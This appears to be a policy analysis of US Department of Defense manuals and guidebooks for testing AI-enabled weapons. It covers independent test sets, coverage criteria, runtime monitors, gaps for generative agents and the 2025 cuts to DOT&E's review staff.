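Under Manual 5000.100, planners have to describe each test event in enough detail to justify its size. The description includes the objective, the environment, the threats, the response variables, the factors and levels, the sample size and, "where appropriate", measures such as power and confidence. In 2010, Gilmore told the test agencies to include much the same items. In one place, the manual carelessly lists factors and levels as examples of response variables, although testers set the factors and measure the responses. Planners may also give a process for deciding the scope of a test instead of a fixed number of runs, which allows sequential tests.

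The rules set no minimum statistical power. A plan with a 50 per cent chance of detecting an important effect would comply if the planners reported that figure and the Director accepted it.

Planners must also review the operational mode summary and mission profile, which describes how often forces expect to use a system in each of its modes. Those frequencies could serve as weights for estimating accuracy in the field, but the manual contains no instruction to weight test results by them, and the modes may be too coarse. For example, a profile may give the number of surveillance missions without showing how many take place in woods at night.

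### A test set that developers never see

Manual 5000.101 focuses more on data than on test points, and it distinguishes four data sets. Developers fit the model to a training set and tune it with a validation set. They share a third set with the government's testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It must share no instances with the other three and must represent real operations. It should also include unfamiliar inputs and allow for erroneous ones.

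Secrecy matters because the manual provides for repeated training until the model reaches the required performance, and a version can reach it by luck. Suppose the requirement is 80 per cent, every version of the model is truly right 78 per cent of the time, and developers try each version on a fresh random sample of 200 images. Each version then has about a 27 per cent chance of scoring at least 80 per cent, and there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one of five versions will do so. A final test on images that played no part in choosing the version would remove this bias.

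The ban on common instances still lets near-duplicates appear in both the training set and the independent set. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart are different instances, so one could go in each set. Shaya's radar experiments showed how far accuracy can fall on scenes outside the training data. Testers could avoid an inflated score by splitting the data by flight, site and vehicle, but the manual does not require it.

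Combining representative and unfamiliar inputs in one set also makes a single accuracy figure hard to interpret. A model that is right on 95 per cent of familiar inputs and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones scores 91.5 per cent when a tenth of the set is unfamiliar and 81 per cent when four-tenths are, so testers need to report the two groups separately. Scores will also be hard to compare over time because, under the manual, the independent set should grow. If the new images are harder than the old ones, the score will fall even though the model has not changed.

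### Adequacy criteria without thresholds

Manual 5000.101 leaves the test agencies to define their own criteria for adequate data and offers two examples. The first is the diversity of the test set, meaning how much it differs from the training set. The second is whether the data contain the interactions between features that occur in the operational environment, which closely resembles the coverage measures that Lanus, Freeman and colleagues developed.

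The manual also names combinatorial, differential and fuzz testing as examples of current science. Differential testing runs similar programs on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault, as Dola and colleagues did with pairs of networks. Fuzz testing feeds a program random and unexpected inputs. All three mainly find failures, and none by itself estimates how often the system will succeed in use. The procedures do not mention designed experiments, factors or power, but they keep the old purpose by requiring the agencies to collect evidence and give a rationale for performance "across the full space".

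This is a change of emphasis for the office, which said in 2013 that covering arrays were in most cases inappropriate for characterising performance. The manual's glossary also overstates combinatorial testing by describing it as a technique that aims to test all possible interactions. A covering array includes every combination of settings only for groups of a chosen number of factors.

Neither adequacy criterion has a threshold, and it is hard to see what a sensible one would be. Suppose planners have ten factors with three levels each and promise to cover 90 per cent of the 3,240 three-way combinations. The data could then lack 324 of them. The coverage figure would be the same whether those included woods at night with the unfamiliar camouflage pattern or were all combinations that hardly ever occur.

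It is unclear even whether more diversity is better. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, which the developmental test office issued in February 2025, notes that testers learn little about new conditions from a test set too similar to the training data, and that a set too different from it may make the model fail without teaching them much.

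Two months after DOT&E offered the second criterion as an example, the developmental test office wrote in the AI guidebook that metrics for how well data match the expected operating environment were generally lacking, and that expert judgement would probably have to suffice until later tests. It described combinatorial coverage as a research topic. The calculation is easy if testers can compare the data with a list of the combinations that occur in the field, but such a list may not exist for a new weapon or theatre of war.

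Comparing test data with training data also requires access to the training data. Manual 5000.101 makes the programme manager responsible for getting it and tells the test agencies to help shape the contract. They have reason to do so early, because the AI guidebook warns that default contract language on "data" may not cover the datasets used to train, validate and test a model.

### What the guidebooks keep

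The developmental test office published a second guidebook in September 2025, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes AI across the Department, issued its own test frameworks in 2024. The table compares these with the two manuals. Its CDAO entries follow the summary in the AI guidebook.

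| Document | Designed experiments | Data or scenario coverage | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.100 | Factors, levels, sample size and, where appropriate, power | Refers AI matters to Manual 5000.101 | Minimum power |
| Manual 5000.101 | Not mentioned in the procedures | Diversity and feature interactions | Thresholds |
| CDAO frameworks | Kept for tests under realistic mission conditions | Extra attention to edge cases and sparse training data | New methods and metrics that testers may need |
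| AI guidebook | Possibly suitable for average performance | Coverage measures as research topics | How to measure the match with the field |
| Autonomy guidebook | Kept, with sequential and Bayesian methods | Randomised scenarios and boundary searches | How many tests are enough |

The AI guidebook says that a designed experiment might characterise a learned system's average performance, but that finding its worst behaviour requires a sequential search by testers who try to make it fail. It explains that analysts interpolate between the tested points and judge the possible error from the variation they saw at those points. If the system fails somewhere in between, the fitted model will make it look more predictable than it is. The evidence from vision models supports using different methods for the two tasks.

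The two test offices classify combinatorial methods differently. DOT&E lists combinatorial testing among the latest advances, while the developmental test office lists both covering arrays and designed experiments among the standard techniques that may not be enough.

A search for failures may miss the worst case. The AI guidebook therefore suggests adding formal methods, which can sometimes prove a bound on a trained model's errors. It also discusses runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches between the learned model and a simpler, more dependable one during use. Testers must then also evaluate the monitor and the handover. If the monitor hands over in 5 per cent of missions, a test of 100 missions will include about five handovers, too few for a useful estimate of how often they work.

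The CDAO's position is less consistent. In its framework for operational testing, as summarised in the same guidebook, the CDAO calls for designed experiments but also says that current methods are insufficient because they assume a few test points can predict a system's performance. The two statements are compatible if the first is about average effects and the second is about individual failures, but the summary does not make that distinction. The CDAO also acknowledges that many relevant factors are unknown and that many programmes lack the time, money or staff for a larger test.

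It suggests concentrating tests where the training data are sparse. That should find more failures, but analysts would have to weight the results by expected use to estimate accuracy in the field.

Classical methods are more firmly established in the autonomy guidebook. The developmental test office lists scientific test and analysis techniques as one of three overarching methods and notes that Department regulations require them. These techniques include designed experiments, sequential testing and Bayesian statistics, which combines new results with earlier knowledge. The office estimates that there are billions to trillions of possible conditions and scenarios. Thirty factors with two levels each produce about a billion combinations, and forty produce about a trillion.

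For simulators, the guidebook recommends surrogate models and searches for performance boundaries, including the Johns Hopkins tool that Mullins and colleagues described. It also proposes automatic domain randomisation, in which software varies settings such as weather, lighting, terrain and sensor noise to create many scenarios. The share of failures then depends on the ranges testers choose for these settings, so it does not estimate the failure rate in the field. The autonomy guidebook warns of this bias and leaves experts to choose the ranges.

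### Systems that fall between the documents

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with correct answers. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. If a drone used a supervised network to recognise vehicles and a reinforcement-learned policy to choose its route, the manual would therefore cover only the network. Despite excluding generative AI, the manual requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

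Language-model agents that advise commanders are covered by even less test guidance. They are generative, so Manual 5000.101 does not apply to them. The autonomy guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically. The AI guidebook introduces generative AI but calls its testing a discipline in its infancy and leaves fuller treatment to later editions. The Department is already developing such agents in its Agent Network project.

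Manual 5000.100 still applies to such a system, because it covers every system that the Department buys through its ordinary acquisition process. Planners therefore have to state responses, factors and a sample size, but they lack official guidance on the questions specific to agents, such as whether to count a decision or a whole mission as one trial.

### Tools that depend on simulators

The Department has software for some of this work. The CDAO runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a programme of shared test tools. The AI guidebook also mentions several tools that search for failures automatically, using each test's result to choose the next test. All of these search tools need a simulated environment that an authority has accredited, or officially accepted, for that particular use.

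That requirement was hard to meet in early 2025. According to the guidebook, the CDAO considered simulations not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions. Even a simulator that the Department had already validated for conventional systems would probably need to be validated again for AI. For example, a flight simulator may reproduce an aircraft's motion accurately but draw grass in a way that changes a neural network's outputs.

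Research funded by DOT&E has the same weakness. Seif, Yang and colleagues tried their multi-fidelity method only in simulation, and Lanus and Freeman's evidence on coverage comes largely from stored images. These results justify trying the methods in an operational test but do not show how well the methods would work there.

### Fewer people to review the plans

The rules contain few numbers, so they depend on reviewers who can judge whether a plan's factors, data and sample size suit the system. Gilmore refused to write a "cookbook" because programmes differ too much, and a universal coverage threshold would make little sense for the same reason. But DOT&E now has fewer reviewers qualified to make these judgements.

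In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. His memorandum cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that it might leave the office unable to oversee critical programmes adequately. The office also lost support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Lillard and Freeman had worked on test statistics for the office.

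Carroll Quade, who was performing the duties of DOT&E's Director, wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing and to provide rigorous, independent evaluations.

The cut weakens the independent check of what test teams propose, such as whether the independent images come from new sites or whether 80 runs can support the model that the planners want to fit. It does not directly reduce the number of people who run tests, who work for the armed services' own agencies. Manual 5000.101 also requires each programme's test team to include experts in AI and its data.

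Each test plan is likely to require more work. Manual 5000.101 extends testing into a system's years of service, and programme managers must define in advance which changes will trigger a new test. Developers can retrain a vision model every few months, whereas a radar may keep the same software for a long time. The autonomy guidebook describes a test result as only a snapshot for systems that go on learning during use. Testers can automatically rerun stored images with little effort after each change, but someone still has to decide whether those images represent the current mission.

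DOT&E is also reviewing fewer programmes. The Government Accountability Office reported in June 2026 that DOT&E's oversight list had fallen by about a third, from 265 programmes to 173. That is still nearly four programmes for each of DOT&E's 46 people. It is not clear from the total how many of the programmes no longer on the list use learned systems, or how many would have needed a detailed statistical review.

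A programme that is not on the list must still be tested. Manual 5000.100 requires a test strategy, but the programme manager submits it to the milestone decision authority instead of the Director. The milestone decision authority is also the official who decides whether the programme may move to its next stage.
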